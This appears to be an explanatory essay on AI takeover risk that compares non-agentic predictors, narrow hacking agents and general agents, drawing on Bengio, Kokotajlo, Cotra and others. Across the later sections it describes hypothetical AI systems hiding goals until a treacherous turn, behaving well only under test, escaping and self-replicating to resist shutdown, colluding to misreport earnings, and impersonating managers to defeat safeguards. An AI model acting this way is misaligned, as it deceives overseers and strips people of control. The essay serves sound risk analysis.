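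The preference for simple theories halves a theory's initial weight for each extra bit of length, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make it 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues add that planning a takeover would use computing power the system needs for its predictions, making them worse and reducing the theory's weight further. This second argument is less convincing for a goal that stays inactive until a rare opportunity arises, because such a goal would use almost no computing power during training and would incur only the penalty for length.

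Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for part of this case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor works behind a guardrail that withholds an answer if publishing it seems too dangerous. The predictor could still cause a disaster, but only if it underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, assuming dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones and nothing in training favours them.

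A toy calculation shows why it matters whether a predictor's errors are coordinated. Suppose a disaster requires the predictor to underestimate the danger on 50 particular questions, and each error independently has a one-in-ten chance. The chance of all 50 errors is then 1 in 10⁵⁰. But errors often share a cause. A predictor that had learned that AI systems never deceive people might get all 50 questions wrong. So the argument depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare.

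The proof is also deliberately limited to harm from hidden goals in the predictor. It excludes misuse, as well as mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It measures danger by what the predictor's data and prior assumptions imply, so it does not protect against hazards that the data do not indicate. And it does not cover what happens when somebody makes the predictor part of an agent.

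The Scientist AI proposal therefore gives reasons to think that a capable system could stay non-agentic. These reasons justify trying to build one, but they aren't evidence that it works. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only within particular fields, and only on theories short enough for fairly small networks to produce.

### Would people settle for answers?

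In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. Agents are more useful, because a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. A self-driving car that only recommended when to brake would be little use. Agents may also become more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. An agent can decide which experiment to run, which data to collect and which possibilities to explore with more computing power, while a tool can use only what people give it.

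The argument about usefulness has held up well. Bengio and colleagues, who would much prefer tools, wrote in 2025 that the leading companies were increasingly focused on general agents. They attributed this to competition between companies and between countries, which favours systems that can do more without supervision.

They have a partial answer to the argument about intelligence. A Scientist AI could recommend experiments by estimating how much each would reduce its uncertainty. If two theories of a disease predict the same result from a blood test, the test won't help decide between them, so the system would suggest one for which they predict different results. People would then run the experiment and add the result to the data. This might be good enough for medical research, where laboratory work takes much longer than reading a recommendation. Relying on people to run the tests would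 be a serious handicap in writing software, where an agent can run thousands of tests while a person reads the first suggestion.

Even if Gwern is right, tools would not take control. People would stop relying on them and build agents instead, so the safety of tools would protect fewer and fewer people. Bengio and colleagues hope that a useful non-agentic system would make it easier for countries to agree on limits for agents, because they would have less to give up. That depends on how many of the benefits of agents such a system can provide.

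### Persuasion tools

The best-known attempt to describe a takeover without agents is Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*. The essay's subtitle asks whether there could be "AI takeover without AGI or agency". Daniel Kokotajlo had in mind programs that help to change people's minds, many of which already existed in a weak form. They include:

- analysers, which work out which messages succeed with which audiences;
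- feeders, which choose what news and search results people see;
- chatbots, which argue with people directly;
- coaches, which tell a user what to say to a particular person.

A tool of this kind is given a set of beliefs or values and makes people commit to them. Political and religious movements could use it to win recruits and keep members loyal. Large movements would have more money and more records of past conversations, so their tools would improve faster. Kokotajlo thought this would probably lead to fewer, more powerful ideologies whose followers were harder to reason with. Societies would then find it harder to notice and solve problems, including those that AI creates.

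He expected public reasoning to get worse, but not massively, because progress would be gradual and people's defences would improve too. He gave about a 5% chance that the problem was potentially more important than traditional AI alignment work.

One commenter on the essay couldn't see why AI systems without goals would want to take over, and asked why it mentioned AI takeover at all. To this commenter, the tools seemed to be a risk factor, or a way for some people to gain power over others. Another thought the essay was not really about AI, because in a contest between ideologies, the ones people find most attractive would win with or without it. On this view, a movement devoted to making paperclips would lose to almost any ordinary set of human values, however good its tools were.

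Kokotajlo conceded that the phrase about takeover had been "a mistake in retrospect", but he defended it, half seriously, by comparing two stories. In the first, a general agent persuades people to conquer the world and fill it with paperclips. People do all the fighting, management and research, yet this is clearly an AI takeover because they are pursuing the agent's goal.

Kokotajlo's other story has no agent. Some people program a persuasion tool to promote paperclips as a joke and try it on themselves. It works, and under its influence they decide to keep using it so that their new values never fade. They then conquer the world as before. People now do the planning as well, but an AI system still causes the world to end up with inhuman values. Kokotajlo called this story extremely unrealistic. He thought a milder version was likely, in which people use such tools to strengthen their existing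 beliefs, and he described that version as a non-central case of takeover.

The comparison shows that people could lose control of their own values without any machine seeking to control them. But "takeover" is the wrong word for this, because the tool makes no decisions and would promote the opposite view if somebody changed its input. If one person chose the input for everyone else, that person would have taken over, whereas nobody would have if everyone chose their own. The paperclip story also depends on people returning to the tool, since the persuasive effects that researchers have measured mostly faded within months.

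### Catastrophe without takeover

Clarke and Martin left open whether non-agentic systems might cause an existential catastrophe in some way other than taking control. Researchers in the survey they cite put an average of 26% of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI on war and misuse without a takeover, though that figure also includes agentic systems.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI could contribute to catastrophe without reaching general intelligence. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk *factor* makes such a catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one, but need not be a catastrophe itself. The usual example is a war between great powers.

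Here is how a risk factor works, using invented numbers. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 1% without a great-power war and 5% with one, and the chance of war is 20%. The overall risk is then 1.8%. If competition over AI raised the chance of war to 30%, the overall risk would be 2.2%, even if no AI system ever harmed anyone directly.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw on a distinction between three kinds of AI risk. Misuse is deliberate harm, accidents result from faults or oversights, and structural risks arise when AI changes the situation in which people make decisions. Non-agentic systems could contribute to all three:

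| Kind of risk | Example | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A terrorist group asks a question-answerer how to make a deadly virus | The group |
| Accident | A classifier mistakes a satellite launch for a nuclear attack, and officers retaliate | The officers and their government |
| Structural | Two countries skip safety tests because each fears the other will get ahead | Both governments |

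People make the decisions in every row. The outcome might be as bad as a takeover or worse, but nobody would have to defeat an AI system to recover from it.

Most of the paper concerns structural risks, especially changes in who holds power. A government that fears falling behind in AI may refuse to cooperate with its rivals and spend more on autonomous weapons. Large technology companies can also resist governments. When Australia proposed a law in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news organisations on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Governments can use face recognition and automated policing to gain power over their citizens. A face-recognition system only matches pictures, but a dictator with millions of cameras could use it to find every organiser of a protest.

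These routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present them as a hypothesis. They do not estimate how much each route adds to the risk, and they largely set aside ways AI might reduce it. Facebook's dispute with Australia also ended in an agreement, so it does not show that such disputes can lead to the collapse of civilisation.

Misuse is the closest of the three to takeover, because a person can supply whatever the tool lacks. A hacking tool might meet only one of Carlsmith's three conditions for a dangerous system, advanced capability, but the intelligence agency using it would supply the other two, planning and strategic awareness. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning its use. With much stronger tools, a small group might seize control of a country or more. This would be a human takeover,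 and others could fight it with familiar methods, such as infiltrating the group, arresting its members or cutting off its access to the tools.

Making AI systems less agentic does little to prevent misuse, because an honest predictor with no goals would be as useful for designing a weapon as for designing a vaccine, unless its guardrail could distinguish between the two uses. Bengio and colleagues say that people might use their system to develop biological weapons or tailored election propaganda, for example.

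## How would a takeover by narrow agents differ from one by general agents?

Suppose a security company trains two agents that differ only in breadth, one narrow and one general, to find weaknesses in its clients' computer networks. It rewards each agent for the number of machines it gains control of. Both acquire the goal of controlling as many computers as possible, whoever owns them. This goal is misaligned because the company wanted to protect its clients' computers.

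One agent, the intruder, is competent only at breaching networks. Its model of the world includes machines, programs, passwords and connections, but not people, money, laws or electricity. The general agent breaches networks equally well and is also competent at most other things people do. Suppose both escape from the company's test environment onto the internet.

Some differences between them follow directly from these definitions. For others, researchers have made a claim about general agents, and the contrast with the intruder is an inference:

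| | Intruder | General agent | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Can evade security software | Can also hide its intentions from people | Bengio and colleagues, for the general agent |
| Routes to power | Breaking into computers | Also persuasion, money, research and politics | The definitions |
| Timing | Acts as soon as it can | Can wait for a better moment | Bengio and colleagues, for the general agent |
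| Human helpers | Cannot recruit any | Can pay, persuade or coerce them | Bengio and colleagues, for the general agent |
| Bargaining | Cannot make or understand an offer | Can make deals, threats and alliances | Bales on what alliances require; the rest follows from the definitions |
| Countermeasures | Looks for another way into the network | Can change its whole approach | The definitions |

### Hiding and waiting

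Bengio and colleagues argue that it would be rational for an AI system weaker than humanity to hide its goals. It would behave as its developers hoped until it was strong enough to stop pretending, a change researchers call a treacherous turn. To plan one, an agent has to know that people are judging it, what would alarm them and what they could do about it, and the intruder's world model contains none of this.

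The intruder can still hide from software, because software is part of its domain. If it tends to lose machines soon after a monitoring program records a burst of traffic, it can learn to send less traffic. But it would do the same in the company's test network, where engineers could see it. It might behave differently in a small test network than in a large real one, but it couldn't do so to pass the test.

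A general agent may also reveal itself early. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent that expects its developers to replace it might act at once, even if it wasn't sure of succeeding. They suggest that developers could in principle get a hidden agent to reveal itself by faking a replacement, though only with extreme care and in an isolated environment. This wouldn't work on the intruder, which has no concept of being replaced, but its developers would also need the trick less because the intruder isn't hiding anything.

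### Routes, speed and countermeasures

Having more routes to power helps an agent even if each route is unlikely to work. Suppose defenders have a 90% chance of blocking any one route. The intruder has only one, so it has a 10% chance of getting through. If the general agent has five routes and the defenders' successes are independent, its chance of getting through on at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The real advantage could be smaller, because a government that is good at stopping one kind of attack may be good at stopping others. It could also be larger, because a general agent can combine routes, for instance by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

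A narrow agent's takeover attempt would probably be more sudden and conspicuous than a general agent's, though neither agent is clearly faster. Both spread through networks at the same rate, but the narrow agent starts immediately, while the general agent might do nothing suspicious for months.

Clarke and Martin point out that systems can take over with less ability if people have already given them factories, drones or money. A system that provokes opposition from the start has to defeat everyone with almost no resources. The general agent can avoid this by being useful until people depend on it. The intruder can't plan to be useful, but people might still give it a strong position. A company could install it on millions of computers to protect them, since an agent that is good at breaking in is also good at finding weaknesses to repair.

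The two agents also respond differently when people fight back. If a technician unplugs a machine, it disappears from the narrow agent's model, and the agent moves on to the machines it can still reach. The general agent could phone the technician, pretend to be a manager and ask for the cable to be plugged back in.

Both agents could also copy themselves to other machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says a loss of control would require, among other things, persistence, which is the ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown. Its examples of how an AI could persist include replicating itself and deterring the people who want control back. The intruder could replicate itself but could not deter those people. The report judged in February 2026 that AI models could not reliably complete some steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud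 computers. That judgement predates the Hugging Face incident, and an agent that steals computers might not have to pass those checks.

### Helpers, deals and threats

If robots still couldn't do all the physical work, a rogue AI system would need people. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it might influence leaders and public opinion, pay individuals or companies for particular tasks, or hack critical infrastructure, but the intruder could use only the last of these methods.

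A scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how much a general system might gain from human support. Two general systems that began by running companies announce that they are the new government. More than a few percent of people but less than half accept this, including the employees of a robotics company. A world war follows, and the systems' supporters win it with AI help. The survivors lead pleasant lives under AI control while the systems privately build enough robots to run the economy without people. The systems then begin using living things, including people, as fuel and building material.

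The scenario is fictional, so it doesn't show that so many people would change sides. But every stage before the last depends on people understanding what the systems are offering or threatening. The intruder could take over every computer in the robotics company without gaining any employee's support.

According to Bales, alliances would depend on several things, including whether AI systems can do the reasoning that cooperation requires and whether people have anything to offer them. The intruder can't do that reasoning. Narrow agents can learn to cooperate by trial and error, as the pricing agents did, but the intruder couldn't negotiate a truce with a government.

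Bengio and colleagues think people might strike a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving agent that was useful but too weak to disempower them. They expect such a deal to last only until the agent became able to disempower people. Agreements between people or countries tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, but that uncertainty would be gone with a much more capable AI system. Bengio and colleagues compare such a system to an invasive species, which can displace native species because it doesn't depend on them as a predator depends on its prey.

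People couldn't make even a temporary deal with the intruder or deter it, so in this respect the narrow agent is harder to restrain than the general one. Two countries with nuclear weapons may avoid war because each knows that an attack could lead to its own destruction. The intruder has no such knowledge, so it might break into the controls of the power station that supplies its own machines and shut the station down while trying out commands. The general agent would know to leave that station alone.

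### Running the world afterwards

Suppose each agent succeeds in controlling most of the world's networked computers. Those computers still need electricity, repairs and eventually replacement.

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, called a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. To keep their existing machines running, the systems would first need robots to maintain the power supply and buildings. To grow much further, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods, they would also need new science as old sources of energy and materials ran out.

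This is much more demanding than financial independence. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) discusses agents that could acquire the resources to pay for their own operation without human involvement. Such an agent would still depend on people to generate the electricity it buys. The intruder would also depend on people, although it steals its computing power instead of paying for it.

A post from the research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself. The specialised chips that run AI systems last about five to seven years, according to the post. Only a few companies can carry out each step of making new ones, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in their engineers' minds. An AI system might work out how to do everything itself, but it couldn't be confident without practising, and people would be more likely to notice that practice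 than a hidden intention. One commenter objects that the post overlooks obvious partial solutions, such as keeping only a few data centres running, on solar power, and storing spare chips for them.

The self-sufficiency debate is mostly about timing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

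Lee has two main reasons. The first is that robots still lack anything like the dexterity and durability of a human body, and making them cheap and easy to repair could take decades after a good prototype exists. The second is tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

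Cotra replies that developers will train AI systems on this know-how because automating chip production would be very profitable. She also expects future systems to be good at learning unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and experiments. When asked about the thousands of other products that chip production depends on, she says general-purpose robots would probably do much of the work. These replies are about general systems, so if she is right, the general agent could become independent of people fairly soon, but the intruder would be no closer to independence.

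In a later post, Planned Obsolescence defines "adequacy" in a sector of the economy as the point when AI systems can produce anything at all there without people. According to Cotra, no major sector has reached it. If people stopped farming, for instance, the tractors would sit idle. Controlling the tractors' computers would not be enough to bring in a harvest, and a narrow hacking agent has no model of crops.

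But Cotra notes that an agent could stay in control without being self-sufficient, as long as people did the physical work. Lee can imagine an AI system making all of a society's high-level decisions while people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace the people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. Unlike the general agent, the intruder couldn't give these instructions, even to tell a worker which fuse to replace.

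Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to measure this number and track how it falls, because a few hundred people would be much easier to coerce or recruit. A plan with fewer helpers is also easier to keep secret. If each helper independently has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, ten helpers have a 90% chance of keeping it secret, a hundred have a 37% chance, and a thousand have about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

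The general agent would also find it hard to hide preparations to operate without people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that a hostile AI system would first need a robot economy comparable in size to the existing world economy. The general agent would therefore have good reasons to keep people alive and working long after it took control.

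The intruder, by contrast, could destroy the infrastructure it runs on. As it filled the world's computers with its own programs, those computers would stop doing jobs such as processing payments, scheduling deliveries and balancing electricity grids. Some people expect most grids to fail within days without maintenance, while others think that some hydroelectric plants could run for weeks or months and solar panels for much longer. Each local blackout would shut down more of the intruder's machines, and it would lack the skills to get them running again.

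The intruder could cause a terrible collapse without gaining lasting control. In Bales's terms, it might incapacitate a great many people by depriving them of food and shelter, but it would not disenfranchise humanity for long. The survivors would decide what to rebuild, probably starting with machines that had never been online. The general agent might instead leave people comfortable but with no say in the future.

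### Would narrow agents provide a warning?

Clarke and Martin use the term "warning shots" for small or medium-sized accidents that reveal a danger from AI. They expect more of these from systems that can't foresee that an accident would get them shut down. In one of their examples, a factory's AI system colludes with the AI auditors to report earnings that don't exist. If these systems could foresee that someone would eventually find out, they might wait until they were too powerful to punish. A narrow agent that can't reason about punishment would keep causing visible accidents.

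To benefit from a warning, people have to work out what went wrong and fix it. Clarke and Martin think the danger is greatest when fixes work for weaker systems but fail for stronger ones. If fixes always worked, people could correct AI systems one mistake at a time, and if they never worked, the repeated accidents might persuade people to stop. But when fixes work only for weaker systems, each success encourages people to hand over more decisions, until a system arrives that they can't fix.

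Experience with narrow agents could create this kind of false confidence. Suppose the security company responds to the intruder's first escape by reducing its reward whenever a monitoring program catches it outside the test network. If the program watches every exit, the intruder will learn to stay inside. The same penalty might teach the general agent to stay inside only while somebody is watching. Engineers who have fixed a dozen narrow agents this way might trust the general one too much.

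Warnings can also do more harm than good. Accidents could destroy the institutions and trust people would need in order to agree on limits for later systems, as in Clarke and Martin's scenario of compounding disasters. If the intruder wiped out government records and kept telephone networks down for months, the attack would be a clear warning, but it would also make an organised response much harder.

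Whether people would act on a warning is uncertain. Clarke and Martin compare two precedents. Governments built nuclear weapons but did not use them in every war where they might have brought a temporary advantage. Yet people kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. The two cases differ partly in how soon the damage follows the benefit and whether it falls on those who profit. The intruder's damage would be quick and obvious, which should encourage restraint. But much of it would fall on people other than the company that built the agent, as with pollution.

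### Proposals to keep AI narrow

Breadth makes an agent better at hiding, recruiting and holding on to power, so some people propose limiting agents' breadth as a safety measure. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents might be safe enough to use. They also suggest restricting each agent's actions to its speciality, such as driving a car or running drug-discovery equipment, and having a non-agentic predictor check its proposed actions.

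This argument is convincing for a car that can only steer, brake and accelerate. It is less convincing for the intruder, because every successful break-in lets it take more kinds of action. A developer could confine the intruder to a physically separate network, but the intruder could then test only that network.

Aguirre wants the whole industry to avoid combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Developers would instead build "Tool AI" that people can control. He argues in Keep the Future Human that these tools could provide almost everything people want from AI, and that giving up AGI would improve national security. To prevent the combination, he calls for hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability at roughly the human level. He says this would take less international cooperation than one might think.

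One objection is that the intruder is autonomous and, within its field, extremely intelligent, but not general. A rule against combining all three properties would reduce the risk of lasting takeover, but stopping people from building an agent that could cause a collapse would require separate rules for dangerous specialities.

Enforcement is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can overcome the competition that pushes developers towards more autonomous systems. An inspector would also have to judge how general a system was, which could change when somebody gave it new tools. Aguirre acknowledges that a few people could gain too much power by controlling AI tools.

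Michael Vermeer of RAND, writing in Scientific American, rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits. This objection is weaker against Aguirre, who wants to keep most of those benefits. Their disagreement would depend on how much tools can do, and Gwern's argument that agents are more useful than tools suggests that Aguirre may be too optimistic.

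In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to work on what he calls humanist superintelligence. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", rather than unlimited and highly autonomous. Suleyman's examples include AI that improves battery storage or develops new molecules. He says in a news report carried by LexisNexis that such specialist models could reach superhuman performance with "virtually no existential risk whatsoever".

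That seems plausible for takeover by a battery-design system. But the system may be safe mainly because it proposes designs that people then carry out. The intruder is just as specialised and much more dangerous. Specialisation, like removing agency, does little to prevent misuse.

Some of Microsoft's planned products are not very narrow. In an article republished by Business & Finance, Suleyman promises AI companions that ease the burden of daily life and teach each person individually. A good companion would have to understand people and a wide range of subjects, and would have many chances to influence its users. Microsoft's medical diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, has a narrow job but does it by coordinating general-purpose language models, which have broad competence.

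Commercial pressure might further broaden what the systems can do. Fortune (2025) quotes Suleyman as rejecting "narratives about a race to AGI", but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the announcement as a sign that Microsoft intended to catch up in that race. According to Pulse 2.0's *Microsoft Forms MAI Superintelligence Team*, Suleyman also said that alignment can't be a one-time effort, because future systems could keep improving.

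### Safeguards that rely on narrowness

Several simple safeguards would work against the intruder because they depend on things outside its domain. The general agent could get around them:

| Safeguard | Against the intruder | Against the general agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff confirm dangerous commands by telephone | It cannot make or answer a call | It can imitate a manager's voice |
| Vital services have hand-operated backups | It cannot affect them | It can mislead or bribe the operators |
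| Staff can physically disconnect the network | It cannot reach them to interfere | It can persuade them not to, or get someone to reconnect it |
| Developers leave people and organisations out of the training data | It does not learn who could stop it | It needs this knowledge to be general |
| Engineers test it in a realistic copy of the network | It behaves much as it would elsewhere | It may recognise the test and behave well |

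None of these safeguards is perfect, even against the intruder. Staff might approve a dangerous command because the intruder had altered the readings on their screens. It could do this without understanding the staff, if it had learned by trial and error that certain readings came before successful commands. Hand-operated backups are also expensive, and they work only if people practise using them.

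Some methods work better on general agents than on narrow ones. Developers can explain to a general agent why it shouldn't hack into a hospital, and it may have learned to care about the reason. They can also give it an order that covers untested situations. A narrow hacking agent can't understand an explanation about patients, so its developers have to block its access to the hospital or penalise the behaviour in training.

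All the safeguards in the table become weaker if the agent gains a broader world model. For example, the company might connect the intruder to a language model so that it could write reports for clients. The combined system could then have knowledge of what a manager is and what to say on the telephone, even though the intruder's own program hadn't changed. An intruder made by giving a general model extra training in hacking would have this knowledge from the start, and the training might also make it misbehave in other tasks. Before relying on the telephone check, the company would need to test both how well the whole system broke into computers and whether it could pass as a manager.
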